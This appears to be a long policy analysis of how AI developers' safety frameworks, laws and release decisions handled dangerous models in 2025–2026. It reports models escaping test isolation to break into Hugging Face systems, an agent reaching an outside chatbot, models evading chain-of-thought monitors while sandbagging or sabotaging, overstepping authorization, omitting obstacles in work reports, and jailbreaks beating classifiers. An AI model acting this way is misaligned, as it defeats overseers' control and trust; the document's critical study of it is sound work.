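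Each area has two thresholds. A model reaches High in biology if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did. It reaches High in cybersecurity if it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws. It reaches High in self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would.

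The Critical level covers dangers with no real precedent, such as a model that enables an expert to develop a new pathogen as bad as the worst known ones. For self-improvement, one sign that a model had reached this level would be that it cut the time needed to produce a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024, and sustained that pace for several months.

If a model is rated High in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before releasing it and must protect its weights from theft. A High rating in cybersecurity also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. A High rating in self-improvement requires only the protection against theft. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model, and must halt further development until it has specified safeguards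 that would meet the Critical standard.

### How much is enough?

OpenAI has a sound method for measuring a model's hazards. It runs automated tests on every model the framework covers. If the results are unclear, it can order slower studies, such as laboratory experiments or tests by outside specialists. The testers use the best available tools and a version of the model that rarely refuses, because a determined attacker would try to get the same performance. OpenAI treats the result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, since somebody may later find a way to make it perform better.

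The test for safeguards is vaguer. They must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's staff write a report listing how a release could cause such harm, the safeguard against each possibility, how well it works, and the risk that remains. They can argue that jailbreaks will fail, that monitoring will catch misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people will have access. The evidence might come from red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards, or from offering outsiders rewards for finding jailbreaks.

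These tests can count as verification, but OpenAI offers them only as examples and does not commit to running any particular one. It also does not say how often an attack may succeed before a safeguard counts as having failed. A critique published soon after, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the High standard "super vague" for this reason. Some vagueness is hard to avoid, because a jailbreak that gives away a pathogen recipe is far worse than one that produces a clumsy phishing email. OpenAI could still set a maximum attack success rate for each kind of harm before testing, so that nobody could change the limit after seeing the results.

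### Who decides at OpenAI

A group of OpenAI staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides and can accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

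The advisory group is not very independent. OpenAI's leaders appoint its members and chair for limited terms and can decide without its participation, and OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster". The board is formally a stronger check, but a release can go ahead unless the board steps in, whereas a reactor can't start until the NRC makes a finding.

### If a rival goes first

The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also meet these conditions:

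- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

The reasoning is based on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing tools. Suppose a rival publishes the weights of a model that will help a novice make a known pathogen. A would-be terrorist can then download that model, so OpenAI's refusals prevent less harm than before but still frustrate legitimate biologists.

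That is reasonable, but the conditions are weaker than they look. OpenAI itself judges whether the overall risk has gone up, and it can easily be more protective than a rival with no safeguards. If several developers have similar clauses, one careless release could lead them all to loosen their rules. The duty to announce the change is probably the most useful condition, because it lets outsiders challenge the decision.

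The clause is also hard to reconcile with the thresholds. OpenAI compares a model's biological help with that of the tools available in 2021, so that the model does not seem harmless just because other AI models are dangerous too. Once the model has crossed the threshold, however, the clause allows OpenAI to take those other models into account.

### Critical arrives before the new rules

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update its framework before it had one. On 7 August 2026 it determined that Astra might have Critical cyber abilities, and on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating. Between those dates, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) conceded that the company needed a broader approach than the current framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)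 reported that a rewrite was under way. In late November, the April 2025 version still appeared to be the latest public one.

OpenAI has announced new rules one at a time, many of them after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing a frontier training run.

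One of the August rules is more exact than anything in the framework. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The burden of proof is therefore on whoever wants to continue. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used by the activity it monitors. The rule covers training and internal use, though, and OpenAI has published no equally clear condition for canceling a release.

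### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023 and promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not first put the required safeguards in place. Version 3 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Anthropic now commits to delay only if it has a significant lead over its competitors and considers the risk of catastrophe significant.

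One reason Anthropic gave was that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would carry on and set the pace. It also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. One company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards without government help, and governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped in 2023. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping would not have helped anyone.

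The first reason extends OpenAI's rival clause. OpenAI may lower its safeguards after a rival has released something dangerous, whereas Anthropic may keep going because a rival might do so. The second reason is weaker, because if tests cannot show whether a model is dangerous, developers need more caution, or at least better tests. Dropping a promise the company no longer expected to keep has some merit, since a false assurance is worse than none. But a developer that cannot show its safeguards are adequate now has to explain itself, where previously it had to stop.

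Most of that explanation comes in Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every few months. They describe the dangers of its models, the safeguards and the remaining risk. An outside reviewer must examine the reports for some highly capable models. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals with target dates, which it can change. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), one goal was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic declared this goal met in October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with reward programmes it ran on its biological weapons filters between April and September. This was a real test with a stated standard for passing, but Anthropic itself judged the result.

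Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode included the dropped promise in a list of complaints about Anthropic. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a blog post by thezvi, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with a list of costly choices the company had made, such as delaying a model called Mythos and supporting California's AI safety law.

Anthropic has also shown that it can still slow down voluntarily. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using new frontier models to help improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He recommended 60 to 90 days in the same post. The company put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its security by then. The 14-day wait will end whether or not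 anyone has learned anything. The training delay is better designed because it depends on progress on security, but Anthropic alone decides how much is enough.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. When a model reaches one, the company prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, which an internal body must accept before release. Google DeepMind (2025) said its assessments would include explicit decisions on whether a risk is acceptable. In April 2026, the company added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. Its 2025 framework presented many of the safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and warned that the company's adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them too.

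Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts from catastrophic outcomes and rates a model High if it would "substantially contribute" to one. Meta may release a High model only after validated safeguards have reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". It rates a model Critical if the model is dangerous even to develop, or if it would uniquely enable a catastrophe that Meta can't prevent in the planned release. The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk makes the decision.

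Meta's first framework, from 2025, labeled the response to a Critical model "stop development" and the response to a High one "do not release". The new labels are "develop with mitigations" and "deploy with mitigations". The default has moved from stopping to continuing with conditions, but the practical change may be smaller than it sounds because the older version also allowed work to resume once the risk had come down.

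| Developer | What it must show | Must an outsider check? | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe harm | No. OpenAI seeks outside tests if it thinks them warranted and they are available | It may relax its requirements after a rival's release |
| Anthropic | An account of the risks and safeguards in its Risk Reports | Only for some highly capable models | It need not pause without a significant lead |
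| Google DeepMind | A safety case that the remaining risk is acceptable | No | Adoption may depend on what other developers do |
| Meta | Validated safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower" | No. Meta uses outside experts "where appropriate" | At Critical, weight security need only be "commercially practicable" |

### Outsiders with limited access

Some developers have started to give outside evaluators access anyway. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which study how AI models behave. The four groups can see some unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of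 reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

The assessors have less access than an employee does. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the groups seem able to talk to staff and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and it expects to deepen the arrangement.

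Apollo's terms for publishing are better than those limits suggest. thezvi quotes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

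Six people from Apollo will spend four months on the work. They might well discover that a safeguard does not do what OpenAI thinks it does. The agreement gives them a right to report their findings, but OpenAI still decides whether to release the model.

### Protecting the weights

Refusals and monitoring protect a model only while the developer controls it. In 2024, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, proposed five security levels for model weights in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each is defined by the strongest attacker a developer could probably keep out:

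1. An amateur
2. A professional hacker making opportunistic attempts
3. A criminal gang, or an insider
4. A leading state's intelligence service on a routine operation
5. The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority

RAND concluded that no developer could yet reach level 5 and that getting there would take help from governments.

Google DeepMind's framework uses these levels. It recommends roughly level 2 for a model that could help make a biological weapon, level 3 for one that greatly speeds up AI research, and level 4 for one that could automate that research. The recommended minimum for a biological threat would not reliably stop organised criminals, though Google's actual security may be much better than level 2. Anthropic protects its most capable models under a standard called ASL-3, which is meant to defeat most attackers, including criminal groups, but not the most sophisticated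 state operations.

OpenAI sets no level but lists principles, such as giving staff access only to what they need, using several layers of defence, and having outside auditors test the controls. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* adds access controls for unreleased weights, such as approval by more than one person. Meta promises tighter access for High models. For Critical models, the most dangerous ones, it adds the qualification "technically feasible and commercially practicable", which lets it consider cost.

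No developer has published an independent finding that it meets a particular RAND level. OpenAI points to ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 Type II audits, which are standard in the software industry. ISO 27001 certification confirms that a company has a working system for managing information security, and a SOC 2 Type II audit checks whether the company's stated controls operated over a period of months. Outsiders carry out both assessments and can find failures, but neither assessment tests whether a foreign intelligence service could copy the weights.

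Anthropic's experience suggests why that matters. Amodei said the training delay had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Many may have been trivial, and fixing them was worthwhile, but they existed while the company was already operating under its own security standard.

### What the law adds

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. At the end of 2026, the law mostly requires developers to describe what they do.

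The European Union comes closest to demanding proof before release. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

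A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply. A developer that signs it agrees to release a model only after judging the risks acceptable, and to send the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why, normally before release. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the developer releases the model. Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model, unless it is similarly safe to one already assessed or the developer cannot find qualified evaluators. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code. Meta refused, so it must show compliance another way.

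California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments and any part outsiders played in them. It must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law protects employees who raise concerns, and a violation can cost up to $1 million. It does not require an outside audit or any official's approval before release.

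The law holds a developer to its published framework, and OpenAI has designated its governance framework rather than its older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) published the governance framework in May and described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for practices that go beyond legal requirements. The newer document covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Under it, OpenAI will not release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and will record why it accepted a risk and what could undermine that judgement. OpenAI "may" consult outside experts but does not have to. Calvin has similarly complained that Anthropic's separate compliance document contains nothing binding on internal use.

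New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have required a judgement about safety before release, because it banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and replaced most of the bill with disclosure rules close to California's. The amended act kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's, and set up a state office to oversee developers.

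Illinois's SB 315 appears to go further by having independent auditors check whether developers follow their own frameworks. These audits can catch a company that skips tests it promised to run. However, they happen after the fact, and a developer with a weak framework could pass by following it.

States can also sue after something has gone wrong. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control", ITPro reported. Congress could still override much of this state law. According to thezvi, a leaked bill that Anthropic drafted would have displaced significant parts of it and set a very high bar for the federal government to block a release. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* notes that Amodei has since presented his own proposals as a minimum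 and opposed broad federal pre-emption.

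## How did AI developers decide to go ahead, hold back or restrict access in 2025 and 2026?

Between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released some potentially dangerous models with extra safeguards, offered others only to selected customers, and withheld at least one. The companies made these decisions themselves, although the US government intervened over one other model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

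### Claude Opus 4 and the insider exception

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 without knowing whether the model had crossed its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it significantly helps someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. In one of Anthropic's trials, people who used Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people who had only the internet. This result is worrying, but a good written plan doesn't show that a novice could carry it out in a laboratory.

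Anthropic said it could not rule out the danger as clearly as it had for earlier models, so it applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. It could instead have sold the model with the weaker safeguards until studies proved it dangerous, which might have taken months.

The main protection against misuse was a set of classifiers, which are separate AI filters that check requests and answers and block any that would help with such weapons. In February 2025, Anthropic had invited the public to attack a prototype of these filters. Over more than 300,000 chats, four people beat all eight levels of the challenge, and at least one found a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly any forbidden question. Anthropic therefore knew before the launch that skilled people could get past this kind of filter with enough effort.

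ASL-3 also includes protections against theft of the model weights. Anthropic said it had more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Because the weights are a very large file, this limit should slow a theft enough for someone to notice it.

On 14 May, eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed this part of the standard, removing the need to protect the weights against "sophisticated insiders". The term covered anyone who had access, or could request temporary access, to systems that process the weights. That could include much of the technical staff, since the company's researchers work with models every day. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, criticised the change soon after the launch as a weakening of the requirement.

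Anthropic considered the change minor, and it may have been realistic, since it is very hard to stop a trusted engineer from copying a file. But the change lowered the standard just before the company had to meet it. Anthropic could have kept the old requirement, admitted that Opus 4 did not fully meet it, and explained why it was releasing the model anyway. Security would have been the same, and outsiders would have known more clearly what was missing.

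### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, and said it would not release it to the public. In weeks of testing, the model had found thousands of software flaws, including critical ones in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said it first needed to develop safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs". In the meantime, about 50 technology and infrastructure organisations would look for flaws and fix them under Project Glasswing, backed by a $100 million commitment.

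Anthropic's decision on Mythos Preview was similar to one OpenAI made in 2019, although SiliconANGLE's *AI constraints must come before deployment, not after* (2026), an opinion piece by a manager at a security company, calls Anthropic's decision unprecedented. OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a far weaker language model, because it feared misuse. It released that model nine months later, and the fears now look exaggerated. Anthropic had stronger evidence, because Mythos Preview had already found real flaws in widely used software.

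Restricted release works unusually well against attacks on software flaws. Once a maintainer has fixed a flaw and users have installed the fix, attackers can't exploit that flaw against them, so giving defenders a head start permanently removes some of the danger. A head start of a few months would do much less against a biological weapon, because vaccines and treatments usually take longer to develop and distribute. The scheme still left out most organisations, which had to wait for somebody else to find and repair the flaws in their software. It also depended on the developer keeping the model's weights secure.

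### A failure of containment

OpenAI's most serious incident happened during internal testing in July 2026, when models in a cybersecurity evaluation got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and some of Hugging Face's systems. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Anthropic has also reported incidents in which models under test reached other organisations' systems.

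As part of its testing procedure, OpenAI had turned off the safeguards it uses for released models. It said later tests suggested that those safeguards would have prevented the break-in. That may be true, but the models were dangerous partly because the test required them to run without those safeguards. Developers often have to remove a model's refusals to measure what it can do, and the isolated test environment then has to contain whatever the model tries. Developers therefore need to test that environment against equally capable models before the evaluation begins.

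OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and concluded that isolation alone cannot contain highly capable models. It now has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its research systems. This kind of test could have exposed the weakness earlier.

### Two training pauses

OpenAI slowed down because of the incident and early signs that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might be exceptionally good at hacking. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems and tested them by attacking them. It delayed its largest planned training run for longer and used smaller runs to learn how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after introducing new security requirements, but kept some smaller experiments on hold.

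OpenAI used the pause sensibly, to gather evidence, but it did not find every weakness. On 20 September, an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the network settings. The monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began checking it three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the work.

If OpenAI's August rule applied to this alarm, staff missed the rule's 30-minute limit by about two hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers to internet access.

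In November it introduced a system called Control Room, which can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. It works on the infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers don't have to build a stop function into each program. If Control Room fails, frontier research models stop too. These are good features, but a faster stop function won't shorten the time between an alarm and the decision to stop, which seems to have accounted for most of the delay in September.

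### GPT-6 Astra goes from "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. Like Anthropic with Opus 4, OpenAI added protections before it was sure the model needed them.

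Tests soon resolved the uncertainty about the model's abilities. Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests led by experts, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

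On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. The release began two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning. OpenAI published the detailed evidence at launch in the system card, its report on the model's abilities and safeguards, so the public had no time to examine it before the release.

OpenAI gave some cybersecurity customers access to GPT-6 Astra first, then other paying customers except those on the cheapest plan, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. It limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders through Daybreak, its programme for vetted security users.

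Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI acknowledged the restrictions would block some legitimate defensive work. The monitoring could also interrupt long tasks unrelated to security, and OpenAI said it would adjust the safeguards to reduce these interruptions. That is reasonable, but its pre-launch tests become less relevant each time it loosens a safeguard, so it should run them again.

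### What the tests measured

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

These figures are a weaker guide to what a determined attacker could do, because an attacker can try many times and concentrate on the methods that work. OpenAI chose the requests and did not say in its announcement what refusal rate would have been too low for release. The percentage also gives trivial and very harmful successes equal weight, and OpenAI said it was still working with other companies on a common way to rate jailbreaks. However, the figures cover only the model's own refusals. In normal use an attacker also has to get past the classifiers, so 8.5 percent is not the failure rate of the whole system.

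OpenAI based its other main test on the Hugging Face incident. It gave the models very hard or impossible hacking tasks in a simulated environment, with tempting targets planted in the surrounding security systems. Sol went after those targets in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did and still solved some of the tasks honestly. Both models ran without the usual cyber safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 48 percent for Sol in a test it describes similarly. The difference hardly affects the comparison with Astra, but it is a reason not to treat either figure as precise.

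The zero is encouraging because it concerns the behaviour that caused the incident. But it doesn't rule out Astra overstepping its authority in other situations, or failing too rarely for a limited number of runs to detect. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks based on its employees' work, Astra still received flags for more serious misaligned behaviour, though roughly half as many as Sol.

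### Harder to monitor

Astra writes out its reasoning before it answers or acts, and OpenAI's monitors check this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehavior. OpenAI found that Astra could control what it wrote there better than Sol could, and was less likely than Sol to include anything incriminating. In tests where OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately perform badly on an evaluation, and could sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected.

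This matters for two of the arguments behind the release. OpenAI wants monitoring to catch harmful actions that the model's training fails to prevent, but monitoring becomes weaker if the model's reasoning reveals less. A model that can hide poor performance could also make evaluations of its abilities unreliable. This is less pressing for cybersecurity, where OpenAI had already given Astra its highest rating, but it could matter for other dangers.

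OpenAI had mostly told Astra to evade the monitors, so the findings show what Astra can do rather than what it usually does. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding secret reasoning inside innocent-looking text. It also said developers need ways of checking alignment that don't rely on the chain of thought, but it released Astra before it had a proven alternative.

### GPT-6.1 Astra stays unreleased

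In late September OpenAI held back its next update, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg (2026). OpenAI did release GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model in the same series.

OpenAI withheld a finished model because of how it behaved, and there is no public sign that a regulator told it to. This suggests that commercial pressure does not always determine whether a model is released. The decision was probably easier because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, so customers lost only an improvement. OpenAI had also just had another containment failure and was in its second training pause.

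### GPT-6 Cyber

On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised security research, to selected customers it had vetted. It rated the model Critical. OpenAI said its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, and to develop working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. It sent 304 critical findings to the software's maintainers, with suggested fixes.

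OpenAI checks whether the model's behaviour matches each user's permissions, and by default accepts automated requests only from approved networks. It also limits requests that could severely harm critical infrastructure and essential services. In tests without its usual safety instructions, the model exceeded its bounds in 0.07 percent of runs, compared with 5.51 percent for its predecessor. That is about one run in 1,400, so a single user would rarely see it, but it would still happen repeatedly if customers ran the model many thousands of times.

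International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* notes that outsiders had verified little of this. Mozilla classified the Firefox flaws as high severity, which gives some independent support to the claims about the model's ability. The out-of-bounds rate is harder for outsiders to check, although the case for trusting customers with the model depends more on it.

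### GPT-6.2 Astra

Twelve days later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. It described them as its most capable released models for cybersecurity tasks and rated both Critical in that area. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* concluded that OpenAI was now openly selling abilities comparable to those it had just restricted to approved security teams, and that banks should assume attackers now have these abilities.

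This objection is slightly overstated, because the public models refuse many cyber requests that a vetted customer could make to GPT-6 Cyber. But it is partly right. If the public model has similar underlying abilities, limiting the specialist version to vetted customers protects people only as long as the public model keeps refusing such requests.

OpenAI found that those refusals had become less reliable and disclosed the regressions in jailbreak resistance in its system card. Before release, it adjusted when both models refuse high-risk requests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, on the thezvi blog, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the company for reporting this plainly but said the change had fixed only part of the problem. Verification is supposed to catch this kind of decline, and OpenAI's testing did. It is harder to judge whether a partial repair was enough for a model rated Critical, because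 the framework sets no maximum failure rate.

GPT-6.2 Astra was also OpenAI's first public release at the High level for AI self-improvement, although GPT-6.2 Sol fell below that level. OpenAI's framework allowed the release because it requires only stronger protection against theft at this level. Beyond this, OpenAI increased its monitoring and alignment checks. Mowshowitz credited OpenAI for admitting the rating but doubted that the measures would be enough in the cases that matter most.

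The new model also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and it was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Both 6.2 models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

That last problem resembles one of the reasons OpenAI gave for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI released the 6.2 models even though they did worse on this point than the model it was already selling. They may still report more honestly than Astra did, but OpenAI has not published a comparison that would settle this.

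Mowshowitz argues that even the similar alignment scores are bad news, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use. If recognition is increasing, behaviour in ordinary use could get worse without changing the score. This is a good reason to trust the scores less, though it does not show that behaviour outside the tests got worse. Monitoring real use could help determine whether it did, but the model had also become better at evading some of that monitoring.

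OpenAI had clear commercial reasons to release GPT-6.2 Astra. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* said that the model did better than GPT-6 Astra on one test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Bloomberg noted that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and that Anthropic was days away from its stock market debut. These facts show what OpenAI stood to lose by waiting, but they don't prove that it released the model for commercial reasons.

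### How OpenAI says it decides

On 18 November, the day after the release, OpenAI published an account of how it manages risk at three stages. 日本時事新聞 describes each of them:

- **Research.** OpenAI trains and tests the model in isolation from the internet and monitors all its activity. It says it cannot yet rely on alignment alone at this point.
- **Internal use.** Employees use the model for real work outside the isolated systems. It can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages, so OpenAI relies more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring.
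- **Public release.** OpenAI adds more safety tests, including outside tests for its most capable models. Afterwards it also investigates suspicious users across several accounts.

OpenAI gives permission in stages, with a safety review before each move to the next. This has an advantage over the two-step licensing of reactors, because OpenAI can watch the model do real work before deciding whether to sell it. For example, it reviews the alarms from internal use before release. But the models employees use already have access to some of the company's most sensitive systems, so OpenAI gets this evidence by exposing itself to the hazard.

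It is less clear who checks the reviews. According to the Japanese report, the Safety Advisory Group "may" examine the decisions, while a board committee oversees them. OpenAI says it will stop training or withhold a model if the evidence falls short, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra. In September, OpenAI acknowledged that it would be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, and called them an aspiration.

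Critics outside OpenAI focus on the lack of independent checking. thezvi welcomed OpenAI's choice of four outside assessors but argued that they had less access than Sam Altman had promised. The assessors cannot read OpenAI's Slack messages, although an unreleased model in internal use can.

Apollo Research, one of the assessors, will examine four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for undermining their overseers.
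2. Strong tests do not provoke them into doing so.
3. They have not tried it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The last claim looks especially doubtful after the results for both versions of Astra, so the assessment could be very useful. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra one day after it announced the agreements, and Apollo's work will take four months, so the findings can influence only later releases.

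California's lawsuit makes a broader accusation. ITPro quotes the attorney general as saying that OpenAI's culture puts "growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The pauses and the shelved model are evidence that OpenAI does not always do this, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra with weaker results in several safety tests, which is evidence that it sometimes does.

### The decisions compared

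GPT-6.2 Astra is the hardest case to classify because OpenAI tested its safeguards, found some weaker than before, and released the model after partly repairing them.

| Case | What remained unproven | What the developer did | Decision pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Whether it had crossed the weapons threshold, and whether insiders could steal it | Released it with stricter safeguards, after excluding some insiders from the security standard | Lowered standard, for security only |
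| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Safeguards that could block dangerous cyber output | Gave access to about 50 organisations | Restricted release |
| Hugging Face incident, July 2026 | Isolation of models during testing | Tested models internally without the usual safeguards | Internal use, not a release |
| OpenAI's training, August 2026 | Security of the research systems | Continued small runs and delayed the largest | Staged permission, for internal work |
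| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Resistance to new jailbreaks, and monitoring of a model that can hide its reasoning | Released it to paying customers but limited the strongest cyber functions | Restricted release |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Whether it would stay within its authority | Withheld it | Held back |
| GPT-6 Cyber, November 2026 | OpenAI's own figures on how often it goes out of bounds | Gave access to vetted security customers | Restricted release |
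| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Whether the adjusted refusals and weaker monitoring were good enough | Released it before the new outside assessments had reported | No clear match |

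## Why did the US government halt Claude Fable 5 and then let it return?

Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the company shut it off worldwide in response to an order from the US Commerce Department. Officials had learned of a way to bypass the model's safeguards. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, the administration had never before ordered an AI company to restrict access to a model. Officials withdrew the order 18 days later, after Anthropic had strengthened its filters and promised to cooperate more closely on future releases.

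### 9 June: one model under two names

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released the same model in two versions. It gave Claude Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards lifted, only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, who were already using Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model.

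A lot depended on those safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 wrote a full working exploit for flaws in the Firefox browser in 88.4 percent of attempts, in a test that removed some of the browser's usual defences. Opus 4.8, until then Anthropic's most capable public model, did so in 8.8 percent.

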